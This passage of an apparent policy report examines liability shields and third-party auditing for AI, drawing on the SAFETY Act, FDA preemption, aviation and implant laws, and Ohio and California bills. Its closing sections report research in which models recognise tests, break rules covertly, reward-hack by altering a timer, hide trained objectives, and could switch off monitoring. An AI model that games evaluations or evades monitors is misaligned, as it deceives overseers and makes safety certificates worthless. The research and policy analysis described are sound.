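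Maine's project required doctors to sign up, a feature worth copying in any such law because it let the state identify participants and compare claims and premiums with those from before the project. Ohio's cybersecurity act has no sign-up, and eight years later it is still unclear how many companies rely on it.

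## Liability caps and government approval as a shield

A company that relies on Ohio's cybersecurity act learns whether it qualifies for protection only after someone sues it. Under two federal schemes, an agency decides in advance. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews products meant to stop terrorists, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. Passing the strictest version of either review gives a company close to immunity from the claims the scheme covers, which is more protection than any state has given an AI developer.

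### What the SAFETY Act offers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies selling bomb detectors or guard services faced a risk out of proportion to their sales, because a single missed attack could bring thousands of lawsuits. Congress responded in 2002 with the SAFETY Act, short for Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies. Companies choose whether to apply for its liability protection. The Department of Homeland Security's one-page summary, *SAFETY Act*, lists cybersecurity technologies, layered security programmes and industry best practices among the things the act covers.

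The Federal Bar Association (2008) describes an application kit in which applicants provide information about their technology, insurance and need for coverage. Reviewers work largely from test results and operating records that the applicant supplies. The criteria in DHS's *Safety Act Legislation* include earlier use by the US government or demonstrated effectiveness, readiness for immediate use, and a potential liability to third parties that is extraordinarily large or impossible to quantify. DHS also considers whether the company would probably keep the technology off the market without the protection. The AI bills in Ohio and California had no comparable test of additionality.

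DHS can grant three levels of protection:

| Level | What the applicant must show | What it gains | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing designation | The technology is promising but needs more proof | A liability cap during specified tests | Up to three years |
| Designation | Proven effectiveness | A liability cap wherever customers use the technology | Five years, renewable |
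| Certification | Stronger proof of effectiveness, and safety in use | The cap and the government contractor defence | Alongside a designation |

DHS tells a designated company how much insurance to carry, and that amount becomes the most the company can owe for an attack. If a bomb gets past a designated scanner and does $500 million of harm, and DHS required $50 million of insurance, the victims together can collect at most $50 million from the scanner company and its insurer. DHS's *Benefits To Your Company* lists further advantages. Victims can sue only in federal court and cannot win punitive damages. The company pays only its own share of the compensation for losses such as pain and suffering, and the court subtracts what victims receive from other sources, such as health insurance.

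The cap does not always leave victims worse off. An uninsured start-up with $5 million in assets could not pay $500 million, so its victims gain from the compulsory insurance. But if the manufacturer is worth billions, the cap moves nearly all of the loss to the victims. The act also stops DHS from demanding more insurance than a company can buy without unreasonably distorting the price of its product, so the cap depends on what insurers will sell, regardless of how much damage an attack might do.

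Certification goes further by extending the government contractor defence, which courts developed mainly for military suppliers. Under this defence, a company that builds a helicopter to precise specifications approved by the government, and warns of the dangers it knows about, does not owe damages for a bad design. The SAFETY Act requires courts to presume that the defence applies to a certified product, even if the buyer was a private stadium. A victim can overturn the presumption only by showing that the company acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when it gave DHS information.

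Ohio's HB 628 would at least let an injured person point to a broken promise or an unreported risk. Under the SAFETY Act, a certified company that was honest in its application but careless afterwards would apparently stay protected, as long as it sold the product that DHS had reviewed. The protection therefore depends heavily on that review, in which DHS must examine the design and conclude that the product will perform as intended, conform to its specifications and be safe to use. Outsiders can't easily check DHS's work, because its regulation, *6 C.F.R. Part 25*, treats material such as applicants' liability estimates and insurance quotations as confidential.

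In 2008, the government was still struggling to persuade companies to take part, and the Federal Bar Association called the department's record "uneven at best." DHS has since approved hundreds of products and services, including the National Football League's stadium security guidelines. There seems to be no published estimate of whether approved products stop more attacks than others do, and such an estimate would be hard to make because attacks are rare.

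### The Las Vegas lawsuits

On 1 October 2017 a gunman in a room at the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a concert, killing 58 people and wounding hundreds. Many victims sued or threatened to sue MGM Resorts, which owned both the hotel and the concert venue. In July 2018 MGM sued them, naming more than 800 defendants in California and more than 200 in Nevada, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018). It asked the courts to rule that it owed them nothing, and did not seek money from them.

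Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, explains that MGM relied on a designation DHS had given to the services of another company, Contemporary Services Corporation, MGM's main security provider for the concert. Under the act, victims can sue only the seller of an approved technology, not its buyers or suppliers. MGM therefore argued, in CLM's account, that the security firm was the only company the victims could sue. If a court had agreed, one contractor's approval would have barred claims against a hotel owner accused of poor security in its own building.

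Brian Finch, a lawyer at Pillsbury, said MGM was "drawing far too broad of a circle", according to ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*. The act applies only to terrorism, and DHS had not declared the shooting a terrorist attack. Neither had the FBI, because the gunman had no clear motive (Fortune, 2018). But the act defines terrorism by the harm and the weapons, without mentioning motive, so MGM's argument was not hopeless.

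Finch had called the case the first test of the act, but no court ruled on what the act protects. MGM announced a settlement of up to $800 million in October 2019 and later dropped its suits, as JD Supra recounts. A company that seeks approval for legal certainty is therefore still relying mostly on the wording of the statute. MGM settled even though it had an argument that could have reduced its liability to nothing. It may have doubted the argument, or decided that suing survivors of the massacre was doing it more harm than paying them would.

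### Would the same scheme suit AI models?

An AI product built for defence, such as software that looks for intruders in a power company's network, can already apply for this protection like any other cybersecurity technology. General-purpose models are a poor fit, because DHS reviewers ask whether a product works against terrorists, and the main worry about a frontier model is that it might help them. The protection depends on the Secretary of Homeland Security finding that an act of terrorism took place, so it would do nothing for a developer whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. A five-year approval also makes little sense for a model that its developer replaces within months.

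A new law could keep this structure but have an agency test whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, require insurance, and cap liability for misuse at the insured amount. Dean Ball's proposal for certifying frontier developers is similar but relies on private certifiers. The obvious federal reviewer would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models but does not approve them.

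Large developers might not find the cap worth much, since in the earlier example a cap on damages for a rare catastrophe saved the developer less than the testing cost. The SAFETY Act suits small security firms much better than it would suit OpenAI, because liability from a single attack could bankrupt a small firm and its customers may prefer an approved supplier.

### Approval of medical devices

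The FDA reviews medical devices by two main routes. The riskiest devices, such as heart valves, generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer submits clinical studies, the design and the proposed labelling. Most other devices that need a review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court has put the average review at about 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k) application.

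Only premarket approval gives device makers this shield against lawsuits. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from adding to or departing from federal safety requirements for medical devices. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the design or label of an approved device would amount to a state requirement, so federal law barred the claim. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke a state duty that matches a federal one, for instance by departing from the approved design.

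| Product | What the FDA reviews | Can an injured patient sue under state law? |
|---|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness | Mostly not, unless the manufacturer also broke federal requirements |
| Device cleared through 510(k) | Similarity to an existing device | Generally yes |
| Brand-name drug | Safety and effectiveness | Generally yes |
| Generic drug | Equivalence to the brand-name drug | Mostly not over warnings, because the label must match the original |

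The Supreme Court had refused to displace claims over a 510(k) device in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), partly because the FDA had reviewed the device for equivalence, not safety. Drugs don't follow the sensible rule this suggests, that a thorough review earns protection and a light one does not. New drugs go through a review at least as demanding as premarket approval. Yet when Diana Levine lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, the court let her verdict stand in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), although the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The difference is that Congress wrote a clause displacing state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA.

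An AI developer therefore can't expect a demanding test alone to shield it from liability, because a legislature has to provide that protection. Congress could also provide it without requiring any test, and some proposals to displace state AI laws would in effect do so.

### What happened to devices after Riegel

In their working paper *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), which an economics journal published in 2026, Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits against devices with premarket approval fell after 2008. They followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matched mass lawsuits with each company's applications to the FDA. While a company was defending such a lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. Applications recovered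 soon after the litigation ended, and other categories were unaffected. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2024), Galasso and Luo conclude that the fall in lawsuits after Riegel prevented such a slowdown for approved devices.

The lawsuits also seem to have made devices safer, since devices introduced during and after litigation were less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries than those introduced before it. If the lawsuits caused this improvement, a shield that stops them removes some of the pressure to improve. But the study did not test this directly, because it compared devices before and after litigation, not devices with and without the shield. A company facing a mass lawsuit may also hold back its riskier designs, which would make its new products look safer without any improvement in engineering.

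Another of their results is relevant to test records, the cost called K in the decision model. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected injury reports for about 100 product categories in a database it never disclosed. Galasso and Luo found that the chance of a lawsuit depended significantly on whether the public could see such reports. Developers are probably right to worry that an evaluator's published findings will attract plaintiffs.

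The best evidence that a shield can draw companies into a tougher review comes from *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020), which found that approvals rose after Riegel in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. This suggests that manufacturers responded to the removal of liability, but the rise could have two explanations. Manufacturers with some choice of route may have picked premarket approval over 510(k) for the protection, in which case the shield led to extra testing. Or they may have launched a larger number of risky devices because patients could no longer sue over them. The public gains from extra testing but may be worse off with more of these devices on the market.

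### Medical implants

In the 1990s, Congress also passed two laws that cut liability without requiring any testing in return, one for suppliers of materials in medical implants and one for makers of small aircraft. Studies of these laws show the effects of reducing liability on its own, but not whether companies would accept testing in exchange for less liability.

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the process took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, against total revenue from the jaw implants of a few thousand dollars. Other suppliers faced similar suits over silicone breast implants. DuPont stopped selling to makers of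 permanent implants, several large suppliers also left the market, and in one survey about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how the lawsuits affected invention. They sorted American medical device patents into 2,696 narrow classes and compared the classes in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants with the other classes from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not drive the result. After 1990 the average implant class had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the trend elsewhere implied, a 36% fall from the 1.54 or so it would have had without the lawsuits.

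Several checks support the view that suppliers' fear of liability caused the cutback. The two groups of classes had moved together before 1990. Foreign implant makers, who had easier access to foreign suppliers, did not cut back in the same way. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell too, by an estimated 50%, though that figure is less precise. The number of implant operations did not drop, so patient demand had apparently not fallen.

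In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring the suppliers back. The law firm Keller and Heckman describes it as a shield for suppliers against claims by patients harmed by implants. The act lets a supplier ask a court to dismiss the claims against it early in a case. By 2016 suppliers had used the act in five cases and won them all. Patenting of implants caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years after the law passed.

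Galasso and Luo call this last finding only suggestive. The difference between the years before and after the act is only weakly significant (p = 0.086), and implant makers had meanwhile found other materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs. The 36% fall is much better established than the recovery. They also estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure does not fully count the injuries some of those devices would have caused.

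They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where a few large suppliers sell a general-purpose input to many small companies that might go bankrupt after an accident. A model developer could stop selling to medical start-ups, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and its polymer was not at fault, while AI developers want the revenue from medical customers and a model's errors can injure someone. The act protects only suppliers that take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. That is reasonable for a polymer, but a similar rule for AI would reward developers for not testing how their customers use the model.

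### Small aircraft

Aircraft last for decades, and before 1994 a manufacturer could be sued over any plane it had ever built. Cessna and Beech gave up making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats that were at least 18 years old. Production then recovered.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how safety changes when owners lose the right to sue. They compared planes older than 18 with younger ones before and after the act, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft with records from 1982 to 2003 and adjusting for model, year of manufacture and age. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. The fall was also about 11% when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the act had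 passed. It disappeared when they reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, as it should if the real act was the cause.

The published version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), reaches a somewhat larger figure, 13.6% according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The exact size is uncertain. A direct comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15% that was not statistically significant, and the simplest version of the main model gave 19%.

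Pilots and owners apparently became more careful because they could no longer collect from the manufacturer. They retired old planes sooner and cut night flying by about two-thirds from a low base. They also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. The loss of compensation reduced moral hazard among users.

The aircraft study doesn't show that protecting AI developers would also make AI safer. The manufacturers had built the planes at least 18 years earlier and could hardly change them, which makes the comparison clean, but an AI developer can change its model every week. The study therefore can't be used to estimate m, the extra risk that a protected developer creates by taking less care. The implant study can't either, because it counted inventions, not injuries. The device lawsuits suggest that m is above zero but don't provide a figure that would carry over to AI.

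The comparison with pilots also applies only to users who can control the danger. A company that installs an AI agent can restrict what the agent does, so the company might well respond to losing its legal claims as the pilots did. A teenager talking to a chatbot has much less control, and people hurt by a cyberattack someone else launched with a model have none.

### Nuclear power

The United States limits liability for nuclear accidents, but it also requires every commercial reactor to have a federal licence, which involves a detailed safety review and continuing inspection. In the 1950s companies still hesitated to build reactors, because insurers would cover only $60 million of damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor owners buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million of government money on top and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Today the owners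 provide the second layer themselves. After a serious accident each would pay into a common pool, for a total of roughly $16 billion, so every owner has some reason to care how safely the others operate. The cap helped to get reactors built, but it was the licence that required the safety reviews. In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for frontier AI, under which developers would be liable for catastrophes without proof of carelessness, up to a limit, and would have to insure against them. This scheme would be compulsory, unlike those in the SAFETY Act and Ohio's bill, but it would have no equivalent of the nuclear safety reviews unless Congress also required a licence.

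## Who does the testing and who checks the testers

A company has to satisfy a federal agency to earn protection under the SAFETY Act or through premarket approval, but under Ohio's and California's schemes for AI it has to satisfy a private verifier, usually one that it chooses and pays. A verifier that is stricter than its competitors may lose customers, so the state has to supervise the verifiers as well as the developers.

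### Ohio's licence

Ohio's pending HB 628 would require an applicant for a licence to submit a plan to the attorney general. For each risk the applicant wants to assess, the plan would have to define acceptable mitigation, list measurable outcomes that reasonably stand in for it, set starting and target values for those outcomes, and explain how to measure them. For example, a firm that assesses health assistants might ask each one 20,000 dosing questions every quarter and require the share of dangerous answers to fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. If the plan were adequate for only some of the risks, the licence would cover only those.

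The verifier has to decide beforehand what would count as failure, which is easier for common harms than for rare ones. A verifier that sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, it needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. A catastrophe that has never happened has no past rate to start from, so the verifier would have to measure something else, such as the hours that attackers need to get past the safeguards. Nobody knows how well that predicts disasters.

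A verifier may change its plan at any time, and the new version can apply as soon as the attorney general receives notice. The attorney general then has six months to reject it, and a verifier whose plan is rejected has another 30 days to fix it. Verifiers need some freedom because AI tests go out of date quickly, but a verifier under pressure from a client could use a weaker test for about seven months.

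The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill doesn't specify who pays the verifier or forbid fees that depend on the result, and it leaves conflicts of interest to the attorney general's rules. It is stricter about the attorney general's advisory council, whose members may not own shares in AI companies except through funds. They also may not work for a developer or verifier for a year after leaving the council. The bill sets no waiting period for the verifiers' staff.

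The attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan is misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan or loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. The attorney general must also revoke the licence if a system the verifier approved causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent. This last rule gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it applies even when the verifier is not at fault. If each approved system has a 1% chance a year of causing such a harm, a verifier with five clients has a 5% chance of losing its licence in a given year, and one with 100 clients has a 63% chance, even if both do equally good work.

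The attorney general can let the verifier fix the problem instead of revoking its authorization, and probably would if revocation also ended many other clients' protection in court. A large verifier could therefore become too important to remove.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, worries about what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." HB 628 partly addresses this by requiring a verifier to withdraw its approval from a developer that ignores a corrective action. The developer then loses its advantage in court. California's SB 813 gives verifiers no comparable power.

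### California's rules on money and staff

SB 813 has clearer rules about payment. The signed text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The IVO also may not depend on the company for its operations or management.

The ban on result-based fees leaves a more important incentive in place, which is the prospect of repeat business. Suppose a verifier charges $2 million for an audit that costs it $1.6 million. It earns $400,000 whatever it concludes, as the law requires. But if a satisfied developer would hire it again every year for the next five years, a harsh report puts $2 million of future profit at risk.

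The Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. It has to consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's competence. Harm from an audited system is not on the list, so a verifier could approve several systems that later injured people and keep its status unless the state questioned its competence.

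The agency must also accept earlier audits that meet the law's requirements, to avoid duplication. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, these could include audits under ISO/IEC 42001, after a check for gaps. Anthropic is already certified under that standard, so a developer in its position might gain some of the benefit in court without new testing.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers all auditors who check the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029 they must register with the state. Each audit report must include:

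- the scope and objectives;
- the results, with supporting documents;
- remedies for any deficiencies;
- whether the company followed its own safety standards;
- the limits of the audit;
- a signed and dated statement of compliance.

Auditors may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for what is being audited. An engineer who leaves a developer therefore cannot audit his own safety system a few months later. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years.

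Moving from auditor to client is easier than the reverse. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The signed law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor could therefore apply to a leading AI company, which can probably pay far more than a non-profit, the day after signing the report.

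The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but accountants face a tougher rule on this point. Since 2002, federal law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

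| | Ohio HB 628 (pending) | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Licensed verifiers | Auditors that want IVO status | Anyone who sells a covered audit |
| Payment | Left to the attorney general's rules | Market rates, never dependent on the result | No financial interest likely to impair objectivity |
| Grounds for removal | Misleading plan, serious departure from it, lost independence, obsolete methods, or harm from an approved system | Procedures still to come | Breach of the act |
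| What the public can see | Redacted annual report with aggregated results | Redacted annual report on methods and funding | The auditor's registration details |

None of the three laws requires an auditor to publish its report on a particular system. Under AB 1405 the report goes to the company that paid for it.

Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, brought some of California's deadlines forward. It gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The deadline for the register of auditors is less clear, because the law firm's note gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December for key work on the register. That date is probably right, because AB 1405 had allowed until the start of 2029 and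 the note mentions that the order moved some deadlines by about a year.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

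About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate technical teams returned to a random sample of the factories and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and still underreported for the clients that paid them directly, so the difference came from the system more than from the individual auditors.

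The factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the fall coming from the worst polluters. The improvement was modest, but few studies of auditing have measured any effect on the harm itself. The regulator could fine or close a polluting factory, so an honest report could lead to serious penalties. An honest report on an AI system puts much less pressure on the developer if only the developer sees it.

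SB 813's ban on result-based fees would have changed little in Gujarat, because the factories would still have chosen their auditors. The researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so false reports about AI should be harder to catch.

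### Certificates for children's apps

American children's privacy law resembles the AI verification bills more closely, because it gives certified companies a legal benefit. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves private programmes that certify services. Companies choose and pay the programme that certifies them, and a company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule.

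In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Irwin Reyes, Primal Wijesekera, Joel Reardon and colleagues built a system that ran 5,855 popular free Android apps for children and recorded the data the apps sent. About 57% of the apps appeared to break the law. Nearly 5% sent a child's location or contact details without consent, and 40% sent personal information without reasonable security.

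Few of the apps had a certificate, and potential violations were common among those that did. Reyes and colleagues concluded that self-regulation had not clearly raised privacy standards and might have lowered them. Their system could not determine whether an app had broken the law, and the small certified group may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, certifiers could have run the same kind of test on their members rather than rely on what the companies told them.

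The FTC has been slow to act against certifiers. In 2014 it took action against TRUSTe, a company that ran one of the approved programmes and sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe had promised to check its clients every year but skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It paid $200,000 and remained an approved certifier. The FTC first removed a programme in 2021, two decades after approving the first one. Its operator, Aristotle International, had already withdrawn after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to require programmes to publish lists of their members and report more to the agency.

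### Web seals and credit ratings

Websites also bought TRUSTe's general privacy seal to reassure customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for dangers such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did not attract bad sites in the same way.

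In the earlier example, fear of damaging records kept the careless developer away from a serious test, but a test too weak to find anything creates no such records. The careless developer then gains more from the protection than a careful one, because it expects more lawsuits. A lax verifier could therefore attract the developers that most need checking and certify them without finding their faults.

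Credit ratings show that private certificates can be unreliable when the law relies on them. American regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so issuers needed good ratings and paid the agencies for them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 securities backed by pools of debt. Before April 2007, about 91% of those rated triple-A met the agency's own default standard only for the next grade down.

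Payment by issuers does not explain all of this, because the whole market misjudged house prices. An earlier change in who paid Standard & Poor's gives cleaner evidence. In the early 1970s Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did during those years, and that its ratings rose to match Moody's after it began charging issuers in 1974.

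In May 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to new structured securities, a system similar to the one that worked in Gujarat. The final Dodd-Frank Act required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

### Who should hire an AI company's verifier

California is considering a similar change. Newsom's September order asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether frontier developers should have to accept verifiers on site. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduces his four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark.

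The recommendations came out on 16 November in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom presented the 85-page report in Washington two days later, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). It proposes that licensed verifiers assess frontier models continuously, with sufficient access to them, and give regulators their unredacted findings. In practice, that would need something close to an embedded verifier. The proposals are not binding unless the legislature passes a law.

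The report recommends licensing verifiers and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers hire their own auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. SB 813's payment rule leaves this incentive in place, and an evaluator has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

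Random assignment works best if the auditors are interchangeable. Any competent firm in Gujarat could measure particles from a chimney, but a specialist in testing whether models covertly disobey can't easily take over a test of whether they help with biological weapons. There are also very few qualified evaluators, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already use METR. If the state bars everyone with a recent connection to a developer, it may have nobody left to assign.

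Evaluators also depend on developers for more than fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Free access is not a fee, so SB 813's rule against result-based payment might not cover it.

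*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select. Central funding would work even if only one firm were qualified, since a state could collect the fee from the developer, pay the verifier and cover the verifier's computing costs. California's report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for public computing. If audits stay voluntary, the added cost would discourage them.

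### What a clean result is worth

Some bills may give test findings more legal weight than even an honest, well-funded evaluator can justify. One reason is that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham, Giles Edkins, Govind Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models tried to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

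Recognising a test matters legally if the model then behaves differently. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, which cut its rate of covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory. Both studies used 2025 models, and there is little reason to expect later models to be worse at spotting a test.

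Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. They ran cleanly when their software detected an official emissions test and polluted far more on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, which made it easy to assign blame. A model could learn the same behavior in training without anyone intending it, so a developer could hold an incorrect certificate in good faith.

Results also depend on how evaluators score cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. In one case it altered the timer to make its program appear faster. METR thought o3 cheated more on the research tasks partly because it could see how they were scored.

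Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks, completes 35 honestly, fails 35 and cheats on 30. It scores 35% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 65% if the evaluator counts them as successes. A certificate that requires a score below 50% would go to this developer only if the evaluator counted cheating as failure. HB 628 would at least require the verifier to specify its measurement methods in its plan, before it knew which choice suited a client.

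Limited access can also keep evaluators from finding faults. In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, did not. This was one experiment with one planted fault, but an evaluator with only a customer's access would be in the same position as the fourth team.

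OpenAI's assessors have much better access than that, but each covers only part of the company's work. According to ITPro, METR is examining alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish what it finds. A jury told only that four outside organisations assessed the company could easily think the assessments were more complete than they were, which is a good reason for AB 1405's rule that auditors describe the limits of their work.

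In federal court, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges have considered factors such as a method's known error rate and its acceptance among scientists. For most AI safety tests, nobody knows the relevant error rate, which is the share of systems that pass a test and later cause the harm it was meant to rule out. Ohio's presumption against liability would largely avoid the question.

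A fault that an evaluator finds is much better evidence than a clean result. Others can usually reproduce the fault, while a clean result may mean only that the evaluator ran out of time or that the model recognised the test. A court would therefore have good reason to give a bad report more weight than a good one. California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive allows this, but Ohio's presumption would favour the clean result.

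### Checking the company as well as the model

Supporters of verification can accept these problems and still defend it, because a verifier can check the company's conduct without relying on tests to predict the model's behaviour. It can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether managers overruled the safety staff, and how quickly anyone responded to an alert. Those facts don't depend on whether the model recognises a test. HB 628 asks verifiers to look at some facts of this kind, including staff training and protection for whistleblowers.

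A verifier can also watch the system after release, when there is much more evidence. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a product with 10 million conversations a day produces about 100 such failures daily. Software could pick out suspicious conversations for people to read, as far as users' privacy allows. A verifier that sees these results every month will learn more about common harms than it could from one test before launch.

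Monitoring is less useful against rare disasters, because the first failure may itself be the disaster. A verifier would also need to test a monitoring system before relying on its records, since agents could switch off OpenAI's monitoring.

A process audit also needs a good standard to check the process against. Bogen told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best with defined expectations. According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission that the legislature cut from SB 813 would have written both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan for the state to set baseline standards after all. Until the state does so, an auditor may be measuring a company against the company's own promises.

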